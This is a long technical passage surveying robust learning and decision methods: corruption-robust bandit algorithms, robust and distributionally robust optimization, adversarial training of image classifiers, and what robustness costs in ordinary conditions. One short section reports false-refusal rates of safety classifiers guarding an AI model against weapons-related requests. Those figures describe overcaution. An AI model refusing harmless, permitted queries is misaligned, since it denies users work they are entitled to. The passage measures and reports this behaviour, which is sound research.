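Zimmert and Seldin tested several numbers of arms and several gaps Δ, running each setting 100 times for up to 10 million rounds. In the first experiment, the odds were fixed, and the average loss was (1 − Δ)/2 for the best arm and (1 + Δ)/2 for the others. Thompson sampling had the lowest regret. Tsallis-INF with the refined estimate followed closely, and the version with the ordinary estimate came third. UCB1, Exp3 and Exp3++ were well behind, with roughly similar regret. Broad, an earlier best-of-both-worlds method with a logarithmic guarantee, had such large constants that Zimmert and Seldin ruled it out for practical use.

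In the second experiment, the gap between the best arm and the others stayed fixed, but the average losses of all the arms shifted together. In easy periods, the best arm had an average loss of 0 and the others had Δ. In hard periods, these averages were 1 − Δ and 1. Each period was 1.6 times as long as the previous one. UCB1 and Thompson sampling both had almost linear regret, although the same arm was best in every round. The shifts hardly affected the other methods.

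The failure comes from comparing averages that the learner collected at different times. When an easy period follows a hard one, the average observed loss of whichever arm the learner is playing starts to fall. A learner playing a worse arm may therefore keep playing it because it appears to be improving. Importance-weighted totals avoid this because they estimate every arm's losses over the same rounds.

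Such shifts arise when two learners play each other. Suppose a system shows a user two items and records only which one the user prefers. One copy of Tsallis-INF can choose the first item and another copy the second, and the copy whose item the user rejects incurs a loss of 1. An item's expected loss depends on its rival, but the difference in expected loss between any two items is the same against every rival. Zimmert and Seldin prove that the combined regret is logarithmic if the items' appeal is fixed and one item is best, and of order √(KT) if an adversary varies their appeal.

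### Mostly random, partly hostile

Many environments fall between fully random and fully hostile. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) gives click fraud and fake reviews as examples, since they affect only some of the data. In the paper's model, the environment draws random losses and an opponent may then alter them. The corruption level C is the largest change to any arm's loss in each round, summed over all rounds. Unlike the attackers who falsify reports after seeing the chosen arm, this opponent must act before the learner draws an arm, and the learner suffers the altered losses.

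Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of an elimination method side by side, each in a different share of the rounds. A copy that runs in one round out of 100 meets, on average, only a hundredth of the corruption. Such a copy is slow but reliable, and when it eliminates an arm, the faster copies drop that arm too. The learner does not need to know C. Its pseudo-regret is of order

Σₐ (KC + log T)/Δₐ × log(KT),

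where the sum runs over the inferior arms. Here small gaps magnify the effect of corruption.

*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) removed this magnification. Its method, BARBAR, works in periods of rapidly increasing length. In each period, it tries every arm roughly in proportion to one over the square of that arm's estimated gap, using only results from the previous period. It never drops an arm, so it keeps testing those that looked bad because of corruption. Its regret is of order KC plus Σₐ 1/Δₐ times logarithmic factors. But with the constants in the proof and a 1% chance of failure, the first period in the two-route example lasts about 20,400 rounds, during which BARBAR chooses both routes equally often.

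Tsallis-INF needs no modification for this setting. The self-bounding argument gives a pseudo-regret of order

R + √(RC), where R = Σₐ log T/Δₐ.

Gupta and colleagues calculate regret from the true averages, while the other two bounds use the altered losses. The two measures can differ by up to 2C, so the last column of the table adds 2C to the Tsallis-INF bound. The figures are for the two routes over a million rounds, ignoring constants.

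| Corruption level C | Lykouris and colleagues, altered losses | Tsallis-INF, altered losses | Gupta and colleagues, true averages | Tsallis-INF, true averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 69 | 1,050 | 69 |
| 100 | 15,500 | 152 | 1,250 | 352 |
| 1,000 | 146,000 | 332 | 3,050 | 2,332 |
| 10,000 | over 1,000,000 | 900 | 21,050 | 20,900 |

Regret measured on the true averages therefore still grows in proportion to C. Lykouris and colleagues also adapted Auer and Chiang's hidden-change proof to show that a learner with logarithmic pseudo-regret on clean data can, with constant probability, have regret of order C on the altered losses. This does not contradict the √C bound for Tsallis-INF, because games with negative regret can offset games with high regret in the pseudo-regret.

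Exp3++ can withstand corruption that grows in proportion to time, as long as the corruption never reduces a gap by more than half. On the two routes, this means the opponent can change 5 observations of each arm by round 100 and 500 by round 10,000. Gupta and colleagues consider this condition very restrictive because it rules out almost any corruption early on, when a learner is easiest to mislead.

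### Where a price remains

Researchers have since extended these guarantees to richer problems, but some of the extensions have a drawback that does not arise when the type of environment is known.

In linear bandits, a few shared features determine every action's loss, so trying one action also provides information about others. The best possible regret under fixed odds is c* log T, where c* measures the regret incurred in gathering enough information and can be far smaller than 1/Δ. Earlier best-of-both-worlds methods came close to this rate only by testing for an adversary and switching. *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (Zhao and Tan, 2026) presents a regularised method, of the same general type as Tsallis-INF, that does not switch. With d features and K actions, its regret is of order c* log K log T under fixed odds and √(dT log K) against arbitrary losses.

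Corruption still increases regret in this setting. An opponent with a budget of C can cancel a gap of Δ for C/Δ rounds, however informative the other actions are. Zhao and Tan prove that for some problems with a constant c*, every method has regret of at least order √(C/Δ) or √T, whichever is smaller. With infinitely many actions, the gaps can be arbitrarily small. In one such problem, corruption of about √T forces regret of order C^(2/3), so no method can guarantee log T + √C.

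Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes*, study learners whose actions also change a shared state and whose losses can occasionally be very large. They assume only that the average of |loss|^α is bounded for some α above 1 and up to 2. Their method limits the influence of extreme losses and uses Tsallis entropy with the power 1/α. Against an adversary, regret is of order T^(1/α), apart from logarithmic factors. This is √T for α = 2 and T^(2/3) for α = 1.5. With fixed loss distributions, regret is of order log T if the learner knows how actions change the state. If the learner has to discover this, their bound rises to (log T)² and also requires the average loss to stay non-negative after extreme values are cut off.

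A learner may also need to protect an existing system's performance while it looks for something better. Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*, consider a learner that picks a set of arms in each round, such as the links of a network route, and sees the loss of each. Their method mixes a learning algorithm with a known baseline rule and relies more on the algorithm as evidence accumulates that it does better. Its expected loss exceeds the baseline's by at most order log T. Its regret is of order √T, times logarithmic factors, against an adversary, and at most a power of log T when losses follow a fixed distribution with a single best action. An earlier result shows that a learner with worst-case regret of order √T can fall behind a simple average of two options by order √T, so a learner that stays within log T of its baseline must accept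 worst-case regret somewhat above √T. The baseline must also use every arm with positive probability. Otherwise, keeping the extra loss this small can force regret of order T/log T against the best action.

The trade-off is clearest when the learner's only task is to name the best arm after T rounds. *Best of both worlds* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2026), an updated version of a 2018 paper with proofs checked in Lean, studies this problem. Against an adversary, choosing arms uniformly at random is close to optimal. When each arm's odds are fixed, a learner does better by concentrating on the arms that are hard to tell apart. But it cannot identify those arms immediately, and an adversary can exploit its neglect of the other arms early on.

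Order the arms from best to worst, and let Δ₍ₖ₎ be the gap of the k-th arm, with Δ₍₁₎ defined as equal to Δ₍₂₎. The number of rounds needed for a reliable answer is roughly proportional to a measure of difficulty:

- For a learner that knows the odds are fixed, it is the largest value of k/Δ₍ₖ₎².
- For a learner that must also withstand an adversary, it is the largest value of k/(Δ₍₁₎Δ₍ₖ₎).

The two are equal for two arms, but if the gaps grow like √k, the second is √(K/2) times as large. With 200 arms, a robust learner then needs on the order of ten times as many rounds. A learner that beats the second rate by more than a constant factor has an error probability of at least 1/16 on some table of losses, even in a long game. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also give a simple method that nearly reaches this limit in problems with fixed odds. It ranks the arms by their estimated totals and plays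 the k-th arm with probability proportional to 1/k, which for four arms gives 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%.

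## What does robust optimization protect against?

Robust optimization is a method for one-off decisions, where the planner cannot correct a poor choice in a later round as a bandit learner can. For example, an engineer fixes the thickness of a bridge's bars before knowing the loads, and a shop orders stock before knowing the demand.

### One plan for every case

Let x be the plan, z the unknown quantities and ℓ(x, z) the resulting loss. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, contrast two ways to choose x:

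- Stochastic programming minimises the average loss: minₓ E[ℓ(x, z)].
- Robust optimization minimises the worst loss over an uncertainty set U: minₓ max ℓ(x, z), where the maximum is over all z in U.

Suppose a sender must commit to one route for all 10,000 packets. Arm 1's late rate could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7, averaging 0.4, and arm 2's could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65, averaging 0.6. To minimise the average loss, the sender would choose arm 1, with an expected loss of 4,000. Under robust optimization, the sender would choose arm 2, because its worst expected loss is 6,500, compared with 7,000 for arm 1.

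The robust guarantee holds even if an opponent studies the finished plan before choosing z, as long as z stays in U. A bandit learner, however, must hide its current draw from the opponent.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998), in *Robust Convex Optimization*, define the "robust counterpart" of a problem as the version in which every constraint must hold for all data in the uncertainty set U. One of their examples is a frame of thin bars that carries a load at its tip. They computed the stiffest design for that load and found that a different force, only a tenth as large, could make the frame more than 3,000 times less rigid by their measure. When they added small forces in every direction to U, the resulting design withstood them all and was almost as stiff as the first under the main load.

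In *Selected Topics in Robust Convex Optimization*, Nemirovski describes the attitude behind robust optimization as taking full care of data inside the uncertainty set and not caring what happens outside it.

Sometimes every case in the uncertainty set has a valid plan, but no single plan works for all of them. In an example adapted from Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, a planner divides production between two machines but may use a machine only if its yield is at least 1. The two yields always add up to 2, so at least one machine qualifies. But if the planner must commit before learning which machine qualifies, no plan is guaranteed to be valid.

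If some decisions can wait, the planner can commit to rules instead, such as "order 50 units plus half of yesterday's demand". Nemirovski tested such linear rules on 768 randomly generated inventory problems, and in every one their worst-case cost equalled that of the best possible rules. In 11% of the problems, fixing all orders in advance made the worst-case cost more than ten times as high, and in another 15% no fixed plan was valid.

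### The box, the ellipsoid and the budget

Suppose a van carries 2, 3 and 6 crates of three products. The planner expects every crate to weigh 10 kg, but batches vary, so all the crates of one product may each be up to 1 kg heavier or lighter. If zⱼ is the deviation of product j, the load weighs

110 + 2z₁ + 3z₂ + 6z₃ kg.

In general, a plan has to satisfy Σⱼ (āⱼ + dⱼzⱼ)xⱼ ≤ b. Here xⱼ is the number of crates of product j, āⱼ the expected weight of each, dⱼ its largest deviation and b the van's limit. The weight āⱼ + dⱼzⱼ is an uncertain coefficient. Writing yⱼ = dⱼxⱼ for the most that product j can add to the load, the three classic sets give these results:

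| Uncertainty set | Condition on z | Worst extra load | Limit the van needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | every \|zⱼ\| ≤ 1 | Σⱼ yⱼ = 11 | 121 kg |
| Ellipsoid, radius Ω = 1 | Σⱼ zⱼ² ≤ Ω² | Ω√(Σⱼ yⱼ²) = 7 | 117 kg |
| Budget, Γ = 1 | every \|zⱼ\| ≤ 1 and Σⱼ \|zⱼ\| ≤ Γ | largest yⱼ = 6 | 116 kg |
| Budget, Γ = 2 | as above | two largest yⱼ = 6 + 3 = 9 | 119 kg |

The box uncertainty set goes back to Soyster's (1973) *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*. In Soyster's model, each activity's coefficients may lie anywhere in a given set, and the robust problem is an ordinary linear program with every coefficient at its worst value. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski call this case extremely conservative, because the coefficients generally cannot all take their worst values at once.

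Their ellipsoid excludes such extreme combinations. In the van example, the worst case makes the crates 0.29, 0.43 and 0.86 kg too heavy, with the largest deviations where they add the most weight. The ellipsoid also has a statistical justification when the coefficients are random with known averages and covariances. A planner can then shape it so that the robust constraint requires the average load plus Ω standard deviations to stay within the limit. Engineers' three-sigma rule corresponds to Ω = 3.

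*The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2001) proposed the budget, Γ, which lets the planner adjust how cautious the plan is. At most Γ coefficients can reach their worst values together, or more of them can deviate partway. If Γ is 0, the plan has no protection against uncertainty, and if Γ equals the number of uncertain coefficients, the set is Soyster's box. Γ can also be a fraction. In the example, Γ = 1.5 adds 6 + 0.5 × 3 = 7.5 kg.

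### How duality keeps the budget linear

A planner with three products and a budget of 2 could check every pair of products. With 200 coefficients and a budget of 34, there are more than 10³⁸ combinations to check. Bertsimas and Sim avoid this by treating the search for the worst case as a small linear program:

maximise Σⱼ yⱼzⱼ, subject to 0 ≤ zⱼ ≤ 1 and Σⱼ zⱼ ≤ Γ.

Its dual has one variable λ for the budget and one variable pⱼ for each coefficient:

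minimise Γλ + Σⱼ pⱼ, subject to λ + pⱼ ≥ yⱼ, with λ and all pⱼ at least 0.

Any λ and pⱼ that satisfy these conditions give an upper limit on the extra load, because

Σⱼ yⱼzⱼ ≤ Σⱼ (λ + pⱼ)zⱼ ≤ Γλ + Σⱼ pⱼ.

By the duality theorem, the lowest such limit equals the worst extra load exactly. For the van with Γ = 2, λ = 3 and p = (0, 0, 3) give 2 × 3 + 3 = 9. The planner can therefore replace the 10³⁸ checks with

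Σⱼ āⱼxⱼ + Γλ + Σⱼ pⱼ ≤ b and dⱼxⱼ ≤ λ + pⱼ for every j.

These conditions are all linear in x, λ and p, and a problem with 200 uncertain coefficients gains only 201 variables. The ellipsoid's square root instead leads to a conic quadratic program, which is not linear but can also be solved efficiently.

### Where the budget's guarantee becomes statistical

A plan with budget Γ often remains valid even when more than Γ coefficients deviate, because some deviations cancel others. With 200 uncertain coefficients, Bertsimas and Sim's bound shows that Γ = 33.9 keeps the probability of violating the constraint below 1%. That budget covers the worst values of only about a sixth of the coefficients.

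The proof, for a whole number Γ, starts from a plan that leaves room for the Γ largest terms yⱼ. Let r be the smallest of these. If the constraint fails, the other terms must add more than the amount by which the Γ largest fall short of their worst values. Dividing by r turns this into

Σⱼ wⱼzⱼ > Γ,

where wⱼ is 1 for the Γ largest terms and yⱼ/r, which is at most 1, for the others. So the deviations, with weights no larger than 1, must add up to more than Γ. If they are independent and symmetric around zero, the probability of this is at most about that of 200 fair coin tosses giving 34 more heads than tails, which is just under 1%.

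*Probabilistic Guarantees in Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, den Hertog and Pauphilet, 2021) shows that if the deviations are independent and average zero, but need not be symmetric, the probability of a violation is at most e^(−Γ²/(2n)) for n coefficients. With n = 200, this bound is 5.7% for Γ = 33.9, and lowering it to 1% requires Γ = 42.9. Without independence, the paper's bound for 200 equal terms and Γ = 33.9 is about 99%, which is almost no guarantee. Lowering this bound to 1% would take a budget of 607, although a budget of 200 already covers the entire box.

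Dependence between coefficients can make a constraint fail this often even when no adversary chooses them. Suppose damp weather raises all 200 coefficients by a fifth of their maximum deviation, dry weather lowers them by the same amount, and the two are equally likely. Each coefficient's deviation is then small, symmetric and zero on average. But if all the terms are equal, damp weather adds 40 units to a plan with room for 33.9, so the constraint fails half the time.

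An opponent who can move 34 coefficients to their worst values can make the same plan fail whenever they choose. The table shows how this weakness grows with the number of equal terms, using budgets that limit violations to 1% when deviations are independent and average zero.

| Uncertain coefficients | Budget needed | Coefficients an opponent must move |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 10 (100%) |
| 200 | 42.9 | 43 (21.5%) |
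| 10,000 | 303.5 | 304 (3%) |

The budget grows only like √n because independent deviations tend to cancel out. An attacker's changes need not cancel out, so as n grows, the attacker can exceed the budget by controlling a smaller share of the coefficients. Bertsimas and Sim's guarantee therefore covers adversarial changes within the budget but only stochastic ones beyond it. Using Γ = 33.9 against an attacker requires a reason why the attacker cannot change 34 coefficients, and the 1% figure does not provide one because it assumes independent deviations.

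Planners can compute a tighter probability bound once they have a plan. Bertsimas and colleagues replace n in the exponent with a quantity that depends on the terms the plan uses. If a plan with a budget of 33.9 uses only 50 of the 200 coefficients, in equal amounts, the bound falls from 5.7% to 0.001%. The tighter bound still assumes independence, and an opponent who controls 34 of those 50 coefficients can still break the constraint.

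### The worst distribution near the data

Robust optimization treats every value in the set alike, however improbable. Distributionally robust optimization keeps probabilities but lets an imagined opponent choose them:

minₓ max E_P[ℓ(x, z)], where the maximum is over all distributions P in an "ambiguity set".

Kuhn and colleagues credit the idea to Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Very different distributions can have the same mean and variance, so later researchers built ambiguity sets from distributions close to the observed data.

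*Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) measures closeness by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. When packets are either late (loss 1) or on time (loss 0), this is the difference between the two late rates. If 400 of 1,000 packets on arm 1 were late, a ball of radius 0.05 around the data contains every late rate from 0.35 to 0.45, and the planner prepares for 0.45.

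UCB1 uses the optimistic end of such a range. Kuhn and colleagues point out that optimising for the best distribution in an ambiguity set leads to UCB methods. Optimism suits a learner because trying an overrated arm soon reveals the error, whereas a planner who decides only once gets no such correction.

The radius usually reflects sampling error. If the 1,000 packets are independent draws with fixed odds, Hoeffding's inequality implies that a radius of 0.05 covers the true late rate with a probability of at least 98.6%. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give a general formula for m uncertain quantities and N independent draws from one distribution without heavy tails. Once N is large enough, and for m above 2, the radius is

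(ln(c₁/β)/(c₂N))^(1/m),

where β is the accepted probability of missing the true distribution and c₁ and c₂ are constants. With ten quantities, halving the radius takes about a thousand times as much data. They find the formula too conservative in practice and recommend setting the radius by cross-validation, which tests plans on data held back from the planning, or by bootstrapping, which resamples the data.

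None of these methods accounts for an opponent who changes the odds afterwards. *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) describes the resulting plans as robust against sampling errors. With 100,000 packets, a radius of 0.005 gives the same confidence as 0.05 did with 1,000, so more data shrinks the range of changes that the plan covers. If arm 1's late rate jumps from 0.4 to 0.6, the new rate lies far outside either ball. A planner can choose a larger radius to cover a hostile change, but has to base it on what the opponent can do, because that limit can't be estimated from past data.

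A small radius can also permit extreme outcomes if they are rare enough. Suppose z is a packet's delay in minutes and all observed delays were zero. A radius of 0.05 allows 1% of packets to be 5 minutes late, or 0.1% to be 50 minutes late. If the loss is the delay squared, the average loss is 0.25 in the first case and 2.5 in the second. It grows without limit as the delays get rarer and longer, so the planner has to cap the possible delays or use a loss that grows more slowly.

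### Adversarial training

A different version of the Wasserstein distance limits how far any part of the probability can move, instead of the average. Applied to a classifier's inputs, this leads to adversarial training, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy described in 2015. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. Adversarial training chooses the classifier's parameters θ to solve

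min_θ (1/N) Σᵢ max ℓ(θ; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ), where each maximum is over all changes δᵢ of size at most ε.

Here xᵢ is a training input, such as an image, and yᵢ is its correct label. The parameters correspond to the plan, and the permitted changes form the uncertainty set.

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum can be computed exactly. Suppose the classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the results, and decides by whether the total is positive. An opponent who can change every pixel by up to ε can shift the total by up to ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is the same calculation as for Soyster's box. With 1,000 pixels and weights of size 0.01, changing each pixel by 0.1 can shift the total by 1.

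Neural networks have no such formula, so training usually relies on a search:

1. Start from a training image, often with a small random change.
2. Calculate how a change in each pixel would affect the loss, and move the pixels a small step in the direction that raises it.
3. Cut back any change that exceeds the limit ε, and repeat the second step several times.
4. Adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered image.

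The search may stop at a change that is harmful but not the most harmful. If it finds a loss of 0.3, the worst loss is at least 0.3 and could be much higher. Adversarial training therefore minimises an underestimate of the worst-case loss.

Robust planners also face inner problems that they cannot solve exactly, but they approximate them in a way that never accepts an invalid plan. Nemirovski replaces an intractable constraint with a stricter, tractable one, so every plan that satisfies it is valid for the whole uncertainty set, though some valid plans fail it. For some constraints, Nemirovski can limit this excess strictness by showing that any plan that fails would be invalid if the uncertainty set were 57% larger. When a search finds no harmful changes for a classifier, the classifier has no comparable guarantee, even for changes within ε.

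### Choosing the set, and data that respond to the plan

Recent work tries to fit the ambiguity set more closely to the data. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) adjusts the centre of the ball as well as its radius. *Local-discrepancy ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2026) replaces the single radius with several. It measures how far samples from each of several candidate distributions differ from that distribution, then scales the radii to cover the candidates. Both methods make the set a better description of random error, so they still depend on the future resembling the data or the candidates.

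*Strengthened and Faster Linear Approximation to Joint Chance Constraints with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2024) instead sets a limit on cost and finds the plan within that limit that withstands the largest radius. In its experiments, these plans performed slightly better on new data than plans that minimised the permitted probability of a violation. The approach also helps against an opponent, because the planner can learn how large a change the plan withstands without having to guess the opponent's strength first. It does not determine whether the opponent can exceed that radius.

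None of these sets changes with the plan. An opponent may react to the plan as long as its reaction stays inside the set, but the plan itself can push the data outside. Suppose arm 1's late rate is 0.4 + 0.3x when it carries a share x of the traffic, and arm 2's rate is always 0.6. A sender who tests arm 1 with a few packets measures a rate of about 0.4, allows for an error of 0.05, and expects a rate of at most 0.45. If the sender then moves all traffic to arm 1, its rate rises to 0.7, which is higher than arm 2's.

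Decision-dependent models let the ambiguity set vary with x, and *Decision-dependent distributionally robust standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) studies a problem of this kind. In the two-route example, suppose the sender knows how arm 1 responds and allows an error of 0.05 on each route. The worst average loss is

x(0.45 + 0.3x) + 0.65(1 − x).

It is smallest, about 0.62, when the sender puts a third of the traffic on arm 1, compared with 0.75 when all the traffic goes there. But the sender has to know how the late rate responds to x to find this plan, and cannot learn that from tests with light traffic alone.

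## What does planning for the worst case cost when nothing is hostile?

A robust method gives up some performance in ordinary conditions to limit the damage in bad ones. How much it gives up depends on the problem. The loss is extra regret in bandits, a less valuable plan in robust optimization, and more errors on ordinary inputs in machine learning.

### Exp3 when the odds are fixed

With the settings that Auer and colleagues recommend, the original version of Exp3 picks an arm uniformly at random in about 0.9% of rounds for two arms and T = 10,000. Half of these draws land on arm 2, and they alone add about 9 to the regret on the two routes. For T = 1,000,000, the share of random rounds drops to 0.09%, but the added regret rises to about 90. This added regret grows like √T even if the learner identified the better route long ago.

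Without these forced draws, regret is still of order √T if the learner uses a fixed learning rate based on the horizon, as *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025) does. The rate is smaller in a longer game, so the learner takes longer to leave arm 2. If the estimated losses equal their expected values, the regret on the two routes is about 83 in a game of 10,000 rounds and 833 in a game of a million.

Mourtada and Gaïffas (2018), in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime*, proved that Hedge has the same problem under full information. With a fixed learning rate chosen from the horizon, its regret is of order √T even if one arm is clearly the best. If the rate shrinks like 1/√t, regret under fixed odds stays below a constant that doesn't depend on the number of rounds. At that rate, Hedge abandons the worse arms at about the time the best arm's lead becomes reliable, whatever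 the gap. In the two-route example, the fixed rate gives a regret of about 60 after 10,000 rounds and 590 after a million, while the shrinking rate gives about 4 in both cases.

Under bandit feedback, several methods avoid √T regret when the odds are fixed. Seldin, Szepesvári and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation and Analysis of the Performance of the EXP3 Algorithm*, modified Exp3 to reach "logarithmic" regret in that case. Exp3++ also avoids √T regret when the odds are fixed, and keeps regret against an oblivious adversary to at most 4√(TK ln K). Seldin and Lugosi (2017), in *An Improved Parametrization and Analysis of the EXP3++ Algorithm*, point out that its guarantee for fixed odds becomes interesting only once (ln T)²/Δ is below √T. For the two routes, ignoring constants, (ln T)²/Δ is 424 and √T is 100 at 10,000 rounds, and they don't become equal until shortly before a million rounds.

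Tsallis-INF also achieves the best order of regret in both stochastic and adversarial environments. *Adaptive Learning Rate for Follow-the-Regularized-Leader* (2024) reports that, among follow-the-regularized-leader methods, only those with the same regulariser had done so.

### A cargo of 200 items

Bertsimas and Sim measured how much value a planner loses by making a robust choice of cargo from 200 items. The cargo may weigh at most 4,000 units, and each item may be up to 10% heavier or lighter than expected. The budget Γ is the number of items that can reach their maximum weight at the same time.

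| Protection | Γ | Bound on the probability of overload | Value of the cargo | Value given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% | 5,592 | 0 |
| Partial | 14.1 | 17.6% | 5,557 | 0.6% |
| Partial | 25.5 | 4.2% | 5,531 | 1.1% |
| Partial | 36.8 | 0.57% | 5,506 | 1.5% |
| Full | 200 | 0 | 5,283 | 5.5% |

The probabilities for partial protection assume that the weights vary independently and symmetrically. Under that assumption, giving up 86 units of value lowers the bound on the risk to 0.57%, and removing the remaining risk requires giving up another 223. Against an opponent who could choose the weights of 50 items, the planner would need a budget of 50, which reduces the value by about 2%.

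Even full protection, which allows for every item being 10% too heavy, lowers the cargo's value by only 5.5%. The planner has to reduce the expected weight by about 9%, but does so by leaving out the items that are worth least for their weight.

### Accuracy on ordinary images

Adversarial training prepares a classifier for deliberately altered inputs, but it usually causes more errors on unaltered ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measures this increase in errors by comparing 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary models, of the same design where possible. The models sort small photographs into 10 classes (CIFAR-10) or 100 classes (CIFAR-100), or larger ones into 1,000 classes (ImageNet). They fall into four groups. In three, an attacker may change every colour value by up to about 3% of its range for CIFAR and 1.6% for ImageNet. The fourth faces a weaker attack that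 limits the total change to the image.

| Images | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Points lost against a similar ordinary model | Break-even share of attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, weaker attack | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 | 12% |
| ImageNet | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 | 15% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 | 35% |

The last column shows the share of images an attacker would have to alter for the robust model to make fewer errors overall than the ordinary model. It assumes that the ordinary model gets every altered image wrong and that all errors are equally serious. On CIFAR-10, the robust model makes about 76 more errors per 1,000 unaltered images, so it is the better choice only if more than about one image in eight has been altered.

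Bunzel compared about half of the models with a related design because nobody had published the accuracy of an ordinary version. Counting only exact matches, the average accuracy losses range from 4 to 14 points. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models in the groups facing the stronger attack also trained on extra data, which may hide part of the loss. Bunzel suggests that a loss of 2 points may be an acceptable "insurance premium", while a loss of 10 could make a model unusable in production.

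### Harmless questions refused

A system that blocks misuse can also block legitimate use. Anthropic protects its AI model Claude with classifiers that look for requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early prototype refused too many harmless queries and needed a lot of extra computing, and that an updated version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the updated version needed 23.7% more computing, while its successor needs about 1% more and refuses 0.05% of queries.

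Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured the 0.05% rate by running the new system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. The rate counts every query the system would have refused, including dangerous ones, so false refusals made up at most 0.05% of the traffic. The comparison with 0.38% probably exaggerates the benefit of the new design, because the paper also reports a rate of 0.073% for its own implementation of the older one. Two intermediate designs had even lower refusal rates, 0.036% and 0.038%, but needed about 8 and 40 times as much computing as the final system.

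### How likely must an attack be?

Consider again the learner that tests each route 100 times and then commits to the one that looks better. Its regret is about 20 if the odds stay fixed and about 1,940 if they change just after it commits. Exp3's expected regret is at most 167 in either case. If the probability of a hostile change is q, committing has the lower expected regret when

20(1 − q) + 1,940q < 167,

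which means that q must be below 147/1,920, or about 8%. Since 167 is an upper bound, the true threshold may be lower. If Exp3's regret under fixed odds is 83, as estimated above, the threshold falls to about 3%.

The threshold also falls as the game gets longer. Over a million rounds, a learner that tests each route 200 times before committing has an expected regret of about 45 if the odds stay the same and 200,000 if they change. Exp3's regret bound is 1,665, so committing is better only if q, the probability that the odds change, is below about 0.8%.

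These calculations assume that the learner's choice of method does not affect q. That is reasonable if the change would come from roadworks or the weather, but an opponent may attack because the learner has committed. Suppose an attack is worthwhile to the opponent only if it raises the learner's loss by more than 500 units. An attack would raise Exp3's loss by at most 167, so the opponent does nothing. It would raise the committed learner's loss by 1,920, so the opponent attacks in every game. A learner that had used Exp3 for years would have seen no attacks, and if it concluded that q was zero and switched to committing, the attacks would begin.

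The relevant q is therefore the probability that a learner is attacked if it commits. A cautious learner cannot estimate this from its own past games. Bubeck and Slivkins describe a similar trade-off between "attacking" a merely random environment and "defending" against an adversary that targets overly aggressive learners. Randomising can help here too. If the opponent cannot tell which method the learner is using, the learner in this example can commit in up to 19% of its games, chosen at random, before attacks become profitable.

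### Three ways to lower the cost

The simplest way to lose less is to protect against less. In the cargo problem, reducing the budget from 200 to 36.8 recovers almost three quarters of the lost value. Extra caution can also add little protection in adversarial training. In a CIFAR-10 experiment in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), allowing larger changes to the images during part of the training reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 82.1% to 77.6%, while accuracy under the strongest attack tested rose only from 50.7% to 50.9%. Using a smaller uncertainty set is safe only if there is a reason to think that the opponent cannot go beyond it.

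A planner can also keep the same uncertainty set and change the objective. Minimax loss chooses the plan x with the lowest worst-case loss. Minimax regret compares each plan with the best plan for the same case:

minₓ max [ℓ(x, z) − minᵧ ℓ(y, z)],

where the maximum is over all cases z in the set, and y ranges over the available plans.

In the earlier planning example, arm 1's late rate could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7, and arm 2's anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65. The worst cases over 10,000 packets are:

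| Plan | Worst expected loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 7,000 | 1,500 |
| Arm 2 | 6,500 | 5,500 |
| 79% on arm 1, 21% on arm 2 | 6,900 | 1,180 |

Under minimax loss, the sender chooses arm 2. In the worst case, 500 fewer packets are late, but the sender gives up the chance that arm 1 is very good. Under minimax regret, the sender chooses arm 1, or the split if the traffic can be divided.

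A drawback of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose a third route is never late when arm 1's rate is 0.7 but always late otherwise. If the sender must pick a single route, the worst regret is 7,000 for arm 1, 6,500 for arm 2 and at least 9,000 for the new route. A sender using minimax regret would therefore switch from arm 1 to arm 2, although neither has changed. With only the original two routes, minimax regret also leads to a higher worst-case loss, which matters if a loss of 7,000 would ruin the sender and 6,500 would not.

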